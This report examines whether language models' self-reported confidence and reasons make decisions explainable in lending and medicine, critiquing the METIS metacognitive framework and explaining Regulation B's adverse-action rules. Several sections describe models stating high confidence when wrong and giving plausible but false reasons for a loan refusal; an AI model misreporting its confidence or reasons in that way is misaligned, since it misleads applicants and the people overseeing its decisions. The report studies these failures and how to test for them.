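# Whether AI self-monitoring can make model decisions more interpretable and trustworthy in regulated settings

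## What self-monitoring is and how a self-report is judged

Self-monitoring in artificial intelligence is a system's assessment of its own processing or output, used to inform a person or to steer what the system does next. A simple example is a large language model (a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing) answering a question and adding that it is 70% sure. Any statement a model makes about itself, such as its confidence, doubts, reasons or internal state, is a self-report. Psychologists call the human counterpart of self-monitoring metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) adopts their division of it into monitoring, which judges how a task is going, and control, which acts on that judgment, for instance by changing strategy.

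Much of the interest in self-monitoring comes from regulated settings, where the law or a regulator requires reasons for decisions, validation of the system behind them, or human oversight. This report covers two such settings, credit and medicine. Proponents hope self-reports will make decisions there easier to explain, since people could ask a model about its thinking instead of analyzing its internal workings. Liu and colleagues share this hope but call the empirical support for it "somewhat limited".

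A self-report can be judged on whether it tracks the correctness of the output, whether it faithfully describes the computation that produced it, and whether it helps people make better decisions. A report can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Someone validating a credit model can do much of the work with a report that only tracks correctness. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs a faithful report, and a hospital that has a doctor oversee the system's advice needs to know whether the report improves the doctor's decisions.

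### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Using these probabilities is the way to get a confidence score that takes the least computation. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the letter the model picked. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer grows, so some researchers take the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. Both figures measure the probability of a particular wording. "10 cents" and "0.10 dollars" are the same answer, but they compete for probability, so each can score low even when the model puts nearly all its probability on that amount.

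Repeated sampling avoids this problem. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the answers are grouped by meaning. If eight of the ten agree, the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten runs instead of one, and the answers can agree and still be wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts methods by where in the computation they measure uncertainty, gives an example from a very small model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, while its internal state lay near a direction that marks uncertainty.

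A probe is a small classifier that reads that internal state. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, as it processes text. Researchers run the model on questions whose answers they know, record the activations, and train the probe to predict from them whether the model answered correctly. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, did this for nine open models on five multiple-choice tasks. They ranked the answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the answers included so far as they added each one, and averaged those rates. Ranking by the probe's confidence, rather than by the probability the model gave its chosen letter, lowered that average by up to 21.8 percentage points, though it raised the average slightly in four of the 45 pairings of model and task. A probe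 needs labelled examples and access to the activations, and a bank or hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks that access.

The remaining way is to prompt the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The model then writes out a probability, such as 0.9.

Only this last number, the model's stated confidence, is a self-report. Token probabilities, agreement among samples and probe readings are measurements that people take from outside the model. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that a score built on token probabilities comes straight from the model's learned distribution and does not depend on the model's ability to report its own uncertainty. Such a score may predict errors badly. A stated confidence can fail in that way too, but it is also a claim the model makes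 about itself, which can be false.

Some methods fall between self-report and measurement because they ask the model about itself but use the probabilities of its possible replies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one in which the model replies with a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit stands for a band of confidence, so 9 means roughly 95% and 7 roughly 75%. The researchers average these confidence levels across all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives that digit. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4, the most likely digit means 95%, but the average is 87%.

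A user who sees "82% confident" on a screen can't tell which of these sources it came from. A system that shows a clinician a probe's reading monitors itself in the broad sense, even though its language model has produced no self-report.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the frequency of being right, so that of all answers given at 80%, 80% are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by their confidence and, in the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), computes

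$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in the bin, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence of the answers in the bin. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and 0 is perfect.

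Calibration leaves open whether the confidence tells good answers from bad ones. That is discrimination, and its common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of plotting it, but the meaning is simple. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one got the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

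$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Two systems each decide 100 cases and get 80 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| B | 57.5% | 40 | 23 |

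System A is right 80% of the time and states 80%, so its ECE is 0. System B is right on 57 of 60 cases (95%) and 23 of the other 40 (57.5%), which matches its stated confidence in each group, so its ECE is also 0. AUROC compares each of the 80 right answers with each of the 20 wrong ones, making 1,600 pairs. System A states the same confidence for every answer, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5. Under System B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs, 562 pairs tie, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the other 69. Counting each tie as half gives 1,250 out of 1,600, or an AUROC of about 0.78.

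Only System B supports referral, which means passing a case to a person when the system's confidence is too low. If its 40 doubtful cases are referred, the system decides the other 60 (a coverage of 60%) and gets 3 of them wrong (a selective risk of 5%), compared with an error rate of 20% across all 100. But it already had 23 of the 40 referred cases right, so whether referral improves the overall result depends on how well the person decides them. System A provides no basis for choosing which 40 cases to refer, and referring 40 at random would leave the expected error rate at 20%. Eusebi and colleagues note more generally that a constant score equal to the accuracy can have an ECE of 0 and be useless for deciding when to abstain. Neither system has given a reason for any of its 100 decisions.

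The opposite fault is also possible. If System B stated 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 57.5%, the order of the cases would not change, so AUROC would stay at 0.78 and a referral threshold of, say, 95% would still refer the same cases. But ECE would rise to 0.154, and anyone who trusted the 90% figure would badly overestimate how likely those 40 answers were to be correct.

Real models show a similar pattern. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, and stated confidence had a mean ECE of 0.433 and a mean AUROC of 0.702. The stated confidence was too inaccurate to take literally, but it gave some indication of which answers to doubt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a worse pattern in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a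 percentage, these models give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Their confidence is flat, like System A's, but not calibrated as System A's is. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

Both measures also have weaknesses. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) objects that changing the number of bins can change ECE. Averaging within a bin can also hide a single wildly wrong prediction. Suppose a system states 100% on 50 cases and gets 30 right, then states 60% on another 50 and gets all of them right. With ten equal bins, its ECE is 0.4. With two equal bins, both groups fall into the upper bin, the errors cancel, and ECE is 0. AUROC avoids bins, but Liu and colleagues note that it mixes skill at the task with skill at monitoring.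 They describe an alternative from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of how well the system does the task. In one study they cite, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite order.

How a token probability is measured also matters. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text that preceded it when they measured its token probability. The mean AUROC of the token score was 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence had the higher AUROC. An AUROC in a validation file therefore means little unless the file also records the prompt used.

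### Faithfulness

A stated confidence can score well on ECE and AUROC even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Suppose System B reads application forms and states 95% for every typed form and 57.5% for every handwritten one, because its developers noticed that it errs more on handwriting. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.78 and referral works. Yet the stated confidences give no information about the system's own processing, since they and the scores would be the same for a quite different model with the same error rates.

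A stated confidence is faithful if it derives from the model's own uncertainty about the case, and a stated reason is faithful if the factor it names affected the decision. Suppose a lending model refuses an application and cites the applicant's debts, but would have approved an applicant with the same debts at another address. The reason is unfaithful, even if the refusal was sound and the applicant would have defaulted.

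A report can also be faithful but misleading. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nine samples out of ten and states 90% confidence, its report matches its internal uncertainty quite well. Liu and colleagues call this match "faithful calibration" and distinguish it from calibration to accuracy, because a model's internal uncertainty may itself be wrong. In that case, better reporting doesn't help the user, and the model's underlying knowledge has to improve.

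Faithfulness is much harder to test than correctness, because many tasks have an answer key but there is none for what happened inside a model. One approach in the work that Liang and colleagues survey scores a model's stated confidence by how well it agrees with the consistency of repeated samples. This is practical, but it tests less than the definition of faithfulness requires, because two numbers can agree without one causing the other. The rule about typed and handwritten forms might also match the spread of samples, if the model's answers happen to vary more on handwritten forms. Experimenters can get stronger evidence by changing the input or the model's activations and checking whether the report changes with the computation it is supposed to describe.

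### Trust and appropriate reliance

Whether people decide better with a report depends on them as well as on the system, and asking them whether they trust the system does not measure it. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is acting on the advice. A physician relies on a medical system when she accepts its predictions. She may do so with little or no trust in it, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses as "reliance without trust". Someone else may praise the system in a questionnaire but overrule it at work.

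A regulated setting needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. System B shows that good confidence estimates achieve little alone. A clerk who accepts all 100 of its decisions makes 20 errors, the same number he would make without seeing the estimates. A clerk who ignores the system on the 40 doubtful cases and judges them himself discards 23 right answers, so he makes fewer errors overall only if he gets at least 24 of the 40 right.

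Final accuracy is an imprecise measure of whether people rely on an AI system appropriately, because the person and the system may have agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most of which ask people to decide alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. Ten of the studies use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who began right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The review concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people can rely on a system appropriately. Its evidence is limited for lenders and hospitals because 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven only simulated the AI system.

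Agreeing with an AI system's conclusion can also make human reviewers scrutinize its reasoning less, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. A loan officer who would have refused the applicant anyway may therefore be less likely to notice that the reason on the form is false.

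## The metacognitive state vector, a proposal for self-monitoring language models

Ricky Sethi, a computer scientist at Fitchburg State University, and three colleagues designed a framework in which language models score their own confidence, the conflicts in their information and the stakes of a problem. Software uses these scores to decide when the models should do more work. In a January 2026 article for The Conversation, Sethi wrote that such systems can explain their confidence, identify their uncertainties and show why they chose a reasoning strategy, which he called "crucial for building trust in AI systems, especially in regulated industries". As one example, he described a medical system that recognizes an unusual set of symptoms and passes the case to a human expert instead of risking a misdiagnosis.

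On the website for its METIS project (Metacognitive Evaluation of Thoughtful Intelligent Systems), the group also claims an advance in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It promises that users can see why the system chose a processing strategy, what triggered deliberation and how confidence changed.

### The five scores

The core of the framework is the metacognitive state vector, or MSV, a list of five numbers. Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*, proposed it, and Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu (2026), in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation*, turned it into working software. Each score runs from 0 to 100. With the names of the inputs written out, the 2026 formulas are:

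$$
\begin{aligned}
ER &= \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i v_i \\
CE &= \alpha_1 F_1(\text{logical consistency}) + \alpha_2 F_2(\text{factual accuracy}) + \alpha_3 F_3(\text{fit to context}) \\
EM &= \omega_1 K(\text{response, knowledge base}) + \omega_2 H(\text{response, past responses}) + \omega_3 C(\text{prompt, familiar cues}) \\
CI &= \delta_1 D(\text{internal consistency}) + \delta_2 D(\text{source agreement}) + \delta_3 D(\text{stability over time}) \\
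PI &= \beta_1 C(\text{consequences}) + \beta_2 U(\text{urgency}) + \beta_3 I(\text{scope})
\end{aligned}
$$

Emotional response (ER) is a weighted average of the intensities $v_i$ of several emotions, with weights $\epsilon_i$ that sum to 1. It is meant to flag emotionally or ethically charged material that may need more care. Correctness evaluation (CE) is the model's confidence in its answer. If an answer scores 90 for logic, 60 for facts and 80 for fit, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, then CE is 73. Experiential matching (EM) is high when the case resembles something familiar. Conflicting information (CI) is high when an answer contradicts itself, sources disagree or the information changes over time. The terms in the CI formula are named after desirable qualities, but a high total indicates a problem. Problem importance (PI) rises with the consequences, urgency and scope of the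 problem.

Each score is based on a concept from psychology. The METIS project traces correctness evaluation to research on the feeling of knowing, and conflicting information to Botvinick's theory of how the brain monitors conflict. These origins explain why the researchers chose these five scores, but they don't establish that a language model's score measures the same thing as the human concept it is based on.

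The formulas also do not specify where their inputs come from. Rating factual accuracy, for instance, requires knowing the facts. The 2025 paper suggests some instruments, such as a separate model trained to recognize emotions. In the 2026 software, however, the scores are "self-reported", and Courchaine and colleagues leave the validation of each one to future work. Correctness evaluation is therefore a stated confidence, with the same weaknesses as any other stated confidence. The software also does not test whether such a score matches any signal inside the model.

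The 2025 text is also unclear about whether high or low confidence should trigger deliberation. Sethi and colleagues convert the confidence score into an uncertainty signal, 1 − CE, and then write that low values of this signal trigger deliberation. Low uncertainty is high confidence, so read literally, the system would deliberate most on the answers it was most confident in. Their unfamiliarity signal, 1 − EM, has the same problem. (Both formulas need scores on a scale from 0 to 1, because a CE of 30 would otherwise give −29.) The 2026 paper drops the word "low", so the earlier wording was presumably a slip. In the later version, the uncertainty signal triggers deeper analysis, and the unfamiliarity signal prompts exploration when the case is new.

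### From scores to a route

Sethi's group borrows the psychological distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the software, System 1 is one model, or several that answer in parallel and pool their answers. System 2 is a chain in which each model works on what the previous ones wrote. The researchers call each model in the group a node. The 2026 implementation has five phases:

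1. Each node assesses the query and produces its own MSV.
2. The software uses these vectors to give each node a role.
3. It combines the vectors and compares the result with adjustable thresholds to choose System 1 or System 2.
4. The nodes answer the query, in parallel or in sequence.
5. The software merges their contributions, with weights that depend on the MSVs.

A Domain Expert drafts an answer, a Critic looks for weaknesses, an Evaluator judges quality, a Synthesizer combines the results, and a Generalist connects different areas of knowledge. Because several nodes may be best suited to the same role, the software assigns roles with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching people to jobs that maximizes total fit. This avoids a group of five critics with no expert. The chain can stop early, for example when the confidence scores of consecutive steps exceed 85% or conflict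 falls below 20%.

All the nodes in this implementation run Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta that can run on a laptop. The Expert and the Critic are the same model in different roles, so the Expert has no knowledge that the Critic lacks. A second reading may still catch errors, as when a person rereads her own draft, but it is less independent than a review by a model with different training.

Liu and colleagues describe a related system, AutoCrit, which puts agents for reasoning, critique and monitoring in a feedback loop to stop errors from spreading. The MSV differs in how much depends on the scores that models give themselves. These scores help determine which node becomes the expert, whether the system deliberates, when it stops and how much each node counts in the final answer.

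### A worked example

Sethi and colleagues illustrate the 2025 design with three nodes:

| Node | Role | ER | CE | EM | PI | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critic | 20 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | Expert | 10 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | Critic | 40 | 25 | 60 | 40 | 75 |

Node 1 has little confidence and a lot of conflict, and Node 2 is the reverse. A link, or edge, runs from each node to another, and its activation helps set how strongly the first node influences the second. Courchaine and colleagues explain the aim with a comparison to voices: an uncertain node might get a quieter one, and a confident node with little conflict a louder one. With the weights suggested in the 2025 paper, the activation is

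$$\mu = \sigma(0.1\,ER + 0.2\,CE + 0.1\,EM + 0.3\,PI + 0.3\,CI), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/\tau}}$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature τ, here 10, controls how sharply it rises. The sum is 2 + 6 + 7 + 15 + 24 = 54 for Node 1 and 1 + 18 + 8.5 + 21 + 6 = 54.5 for Node 2. Both activations come to about 0.996, so the doubtful node activates as strongly as the confident one.

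The main reason is that every weight is positive, so conflict raises the sum just as confidence does. Node 2 gains 12 points over Node 1 from its higher confidence but loses 18 from its lower conflict, and the other three scores make up the difference. The temperature, τ, then removes most of any remaining difference. Sethi and colleagues set it to 10 because that turns typical sums of 20 to 80 into values from 2 to 8, but over that range σ only rises from 0.88 to nearly 1. Their alternative, scaling the scores to between 0 and 1 and setting τ to 1, gives 0.632 and 0.633 for the two nodes.

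A negative weight on conflict would fix this. At −0.3, with everything else unchanged, the activations would be about 0.65 for Node 1 and 0.99 for Node 2. The paper offers its weights only as possible values, so the design could still work with others. But in its only numerical example, the scores fail to separate doubt from confidence.

In the example, the software also gives more weight to nodes that report more confidence. It chooses the group's role by adding up the confidence behind each role. The two Critics have 30 + 25 = 55 and the Expert has 90, so the group counts as an Expert. The 2026 paper similarly weights each vector by its node's confidence when it combines them for System 2. For these three nodes, that raises average confidence from 48 to 66 and lowers average conflict from 58 to 42. This weighting is sensible if Node 2 is right, but if Node 2 is merely overconfident, it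 downplays warnings from the other two nodes. The paper includes a partial safeguard, which is to detect conflict from a high percentile of the nodes' scores. The 75th percentile here is about 78, so the system would still detect the conflict.

### The evidence so far

Courchaine and colleagues present their software as a proof of concept and illustrate it with three queries. A question about the capital of California stayed on the fast route. A question about how the fast Fourier transform (a method for breaking a signal into frequencies) works triggered System 2, and so did "Do we use 10% of our brain?" The paper reports no accuracy or calibration results and no user study.

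The three routes look sensible, but they don't show whether deliberation was needed. A language model may well explain the Fourier transform correctly on the first attempt. A proper test would run many questions with known answers on the fast route, check whether wrong answers triggered the thresholds more often than right ones, and then count how many errors System 2 corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

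The same three researchers then built a follow-up for the demonstrations track of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference held in August. Sethi, Courchaine and Qiu (2026), in *Principled Role Assignment for Deliberative Reasoning with Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe a version that runs on Llama 3.2 and Qwen models and has an "explainability dashboard". Their slides, *MSV Five-Role Architecture* (2026), give a new rule for choosing the route, with scores from 0 to 1:

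$$\text{activation} = 0.30(1-CE) + 0.25\,CI + 0.25\,PI + 0.20(1-EM)$$

The system deliberates when activation is 0.45 or more. This rule settles the question of sign, since doubt now pushes towards deliberation. It also separates the nodes in the 2025 example, where Node 1 has an activation of 0.595 and Node 2 has 0.285. According to the slides, the existing sigmoid function, σ, had returned about 0.5 for every input, so System 2 always triggered. That is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper, in which the question about California stayed on the fast route, and it is unclear from the slides which software version had the fault.

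Under the new rule, importance can add at most 0.25 to the activation, so high stakes alone never trigger deliberation, which is a weakness in medicine and lending. If a model is wrong about a life-threatening case but scores itself 0.95 for confidence, 0.05 for conflict and 0.95 for familiarity, the activation is only about 0.29 even with importance at its maximum, and the case takes the fast route. This is a realistic scenario, since the small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* gave near-maximum confidence scores even when they were wrong. The rule also leaves out emotional response, although the project's overview lists emotional content among the triggers for System 2.

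Sethi and colleagues report that correctness scores rise and conflict scores fall as an answer passes through the chain, and they take this as validation of their approach. This is weak evidence because the models score themselves, and a model may give a longer, more polished answer a higher score even when the conclusion is still wrong. The slides list tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as future work. Those tests have answer keys, so they could show whether rising scores correspond to better answers.

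The 2025 paper also suggests that the combined MSV could serve as a substitute metric for validating how well a response fits the problem. For a bank or hospital, this would be circular, because someone has to check the score against real outcomes before it can replace them.

A modest improvement would be to compare models' self-assessments with their records. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a system in which each agent states its confidence before attempting a task, and the software tracks the agent's past success rate on that kind of task. A gap between the two numbers is a warning that the self-assessment may be unreliable. For example, an agent that states 0.9 confidence on a type of problem it has solved 60% of the time has a gap of 0.3. A track record can't show whether the agent is wrong in a particular case, but it gives the system a number that the agent did not supply.

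### Explaining a route and explaining a decision

Even without these tests, the MSV display can give one kind of explanation well. For the question about the brain, the follow-up slides show confidence of 0.45, conflict of 0.72, importance of 0.85 and an activation of 0.67. The system deliberated because the activation was above the threshold of 0.45. This explanation is faithful because ordinary program code made the comparison, and anyone can repeat it. No single score triggered deliberation, since removing any one score's full contribution still leaves the activation at least slightly above the threshold.

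That explains why the system spent more computation on a question, but not why the model set the conflict score at 0.72 or why it gave the final answer it did. The METIS project promises to show users which strategy the system chose, what triggered deliberation and how confidence changed. These all describe the route a question took through the system, so the project's claim to make "the reasoning process transparent" goes further than what it promises to show.

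Suppose a lender uses such a system, and a loan application triggers the conflict threshold and is refused after four stages. The dashboard can show the applicant that her case received extra scrutiny and that confidence rose from stage to stage, but not whether her debts, her income or her address led to the refusal. It could show equally detailed information for an approval.

An auditor could still use route explanations to check whether the system deliberated where the lender's policy required it, and a hospital could lower a threshold after finding that too many difficult cases had taken the fast route. The interface in the 2026 paper also lets a user click on a node and read its output. This text comes closer to explaining the decision because later nodes work from it. But it may omit factors that influenced the model that wrote it, so a user cannot be sure from reading the chain why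 the system gave its answer.

Rahman and Qian (2026) give a reason to expect this limit in other systems too. In *Metacognitive Arbitration as Uncertainty Compression in Multi-Agent Language Models*, they argue that metacognition in groups of language models mainly routes and compresses information and does not generate new reasoning. If they are right, a perfectly transparent metacognitive layer would show how information moved between models, but the reasons for the decision would still be in the models that worked on the problem.

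### The wider case for metacognition

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) make a broader argument for systems of this kind in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, a position paper that reports no experiments. They object that AI research puts task performance first and treats capacities such as monitoring uncertainty and correcting errors as extras to add later. They want researchers to evaluate task performance and these capacities together, so that a system's competence includes its ability to regulate its output.

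Ji and colleagues call monitoring metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. A confidence score that only goes into a log would not qualify. The MSV does, because its scores change the route. Ji and colleagues then ask whether a signal is diagnostically valid, and whether the system's policy turns it into actions that improve reliability, usefulness or accountability. The METIS demonstrations show that scores can drive actions, but not yet that the scores are valid or that the actions help.

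Ji and colleagues divide the problem into three levels: the purpose of the monitoring (computational), the procedures that carry it out (algorithmic), and the interface, the workflow and the people accountable for the result (ecological). They argue that failures often come from a mismatch between levels. One of their examples is verbalized uncertainty, a worthwhile target that lacks a reliable signal. The MSV's correctness score, which nobody has yet validated, seems to have the same problem. A good procedure can also fail in use, for instance when people rely too heavily on its advice. Conversely, an organization can have audits and checklists but no signal to trigger them. This would happen in a hospital that required human oversight of doubtful cases without specifying when a case counts as doubtful.

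Ji and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that the word "metacognition" makes machines sound human. They reply that they mean the use of information about a system's own states and outputs to regulate what it does next, not conscious introspection. This function may be spread across models, tools and people. Another objection is that metacognition means slow, resource-intensive reasoning. They reply that more deliberation doesn't always improve judgment and that good regulation can save effort by stopping early. They also accept that regulation could grow without limit once it extends to interfaces and organizations, and propose a higher level of monitoring to keep it in check.

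The reply about introspection weakens the hope of learning a model's reasons by asking it, because on a functional definition a system can count as metacognitive even if its reports do not describe the computation behind its answers. In the 2025 paper, Sethi's group disclaims any demonstration of emergent metacognition in the human sense and presents a framework for allocating resources and improving answers. Sethi writes in the article that the framework does not give machines consciousness or true self-awareness, and that extensive testing is the next phase. These disclaimers are consistent with a method for deciding when to use more computation, but they give much less support to the article's claim about explaining decisions in regulated industries.

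Ji and colleagues take their case study from lending. An automated classifier refuses a loan, and a separate analysis finds a change that would have reversed the result, such as a certain increase in income. Even if the analysis is correct, the resulting advice may not help the applicant. She may have no way to earn more, the analysis may rest on weak causal assumptions, or the lender may change its model before she applies again. Ji and colleagues propose that the system assess these doubts and then present, qualify, revise, redirect or withhold the advice. The metacognitive part governs how the applicant receives the advice, which still comes from the analysis of the classifier.

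## Credit decisions and what the law requires of an explanation

Suppose a bank refuses a woman's application for a car loan, and the system behind the decision gives a confidence, "82% confident", and a reason, "income too low". Credit law gives her a right to reasons, whereas bank supervisors mainly want evidence that the bank's models work.

### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals, called adverse actions. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, these notices are meant to make lending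 decisions transparent and to protect against discrimination.

A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, as quoted in a BankersOnline post, it is too vague to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Telling a rejected applicant that the system was "82% confident" does not give her a reason for the denial under either likely meaning of the figure. If it means that she has an 82% chance of defaulting, it is a score, and telling her that the score was too high amounts to telling her that she did not qualify. If it means that the decision has an 82% chance of being right, it describes the system's reliability and does not identify anything in her application, however high the figure.

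"Income too low" has the right form, but whether it meets the duty depends on how the system reached its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. In that commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because if income had no influence on the decision, the notice is wrong even if the applicant's income is low.

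The commentary requires less than a full explanation in some respects. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. But the lender can't omit a principal reason or replace it with one that sounds more sensible. If the age of a car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

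This matters for language models because they are good at producing plausible reasons. Refusal letters often cite income, debts and payment history, so a model trained on them can write "income too low" even if income did not affect its decision. Regulation B already addresses a similar problem with its sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. Under the instructions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender fails the duty if it ticks the closest item when the factor it actually used is not on the list. A language model that has to pick a reason from the same checklist could easily make the same mistake.

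The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, those factors do not satisfy the ECOA duty, because they explain only the score and the ECOA notice has to explain the lender's decision.

Lenders still need reasons from the machine when they pass doubtful cases to a person. The commentary covers lenders that score applications first and send those in a "gray band" to a loan officer. If the officer refuses one of these, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. If an application passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment alone. A lender that refers low-confidence cases to staff would therefore need to record what both the system and the officer contributed to each refusal.

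### One refusal worked through

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 200, on which more points are always better.

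| Factor | This applicant | Average, just approved | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | 70 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 55 | 60 |
| Payment history | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Length of residence | 50 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | 245 |

The applicant scored 35 points lower on debts and 5 points lower on income than applicants who just passed. Compared with all applicants, she scored 40 points lower on debts, 25 lower on income and 5 lower on payment history. Debts are the largest gap under both methods, so a notice that gives only "income too low" is unlawful because it omits a principal reason. If the bank compared her with all applicants, it would probably list income too. The same refusal can therefore lead to somewhat different lawful notices, and the commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

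The example also shows why it isn't enough for a reason to be true. Another 15 points for income would have taken her to 200, so she would have got the loan with a high enough income. But 15 more points for debts would also have been enough. Testing whether a change in one factor reverses the decision shows that the factor matters, but not that it was the main reason.

Many lenders use models too complex for a table like this and estimate each factor's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages a factor's effect over the different orders in which one could add the factors to the model. For a scorecard that only adds points, the result is the applicant's points on that factor minus the comparison group's average, as in the commentary's methods. In more complex models, factors can interact. If a model refuses only applicants who have both low income and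 high debts, changing either one reverses the refusal, so no calculation can establish that one of them was the sole reason.

If the bank replaces the scorecard with a language model that reads the file and writes "refuse, 82% confident, income too low", the bank has no table of points to check the reason against. It can still rerun the application, once with a higher income and once with lower debts. If only lowering the debts reverses the refusal, the stated reason is probably false. Researchers test language models' stated reasons in much the same way.

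Regulation B does not fit such a model well. It calls any method that is not a statistically sound scoring system "judgmental", and under the commentary, the reasons given in a judgmental system must relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. When a language model decides, there may be no such person. The bank still has a general duty to give the actual factors and is responsible for the notice whether an employee or a model wrote it.

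### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once took the position, in Circular 2022-03, that a lender can't excuse noncompliance by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarizes it. Circular 2023-03, which dealt with the misuse of sample forms, rests on the same duty to give specific reasons that describe the factors the lender actually considered (Justia, 2024).

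The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list (June 2026 version) shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal notice left open that the agency could restore some of the documents, calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025).

The withdrawal removed the agency's explicit position on algorithms, but the duty remains because it comes from the ECOA and Regulation B. In August 2026, the commentary still contained the requirement about factors "actually considered or scored". None of the provisions on reasons makes an exception for opaque models. A lender may reasonably expect less enforcement from the agency now, but the lender would have a weak legal argument for giving an applicant a reason it could not support.

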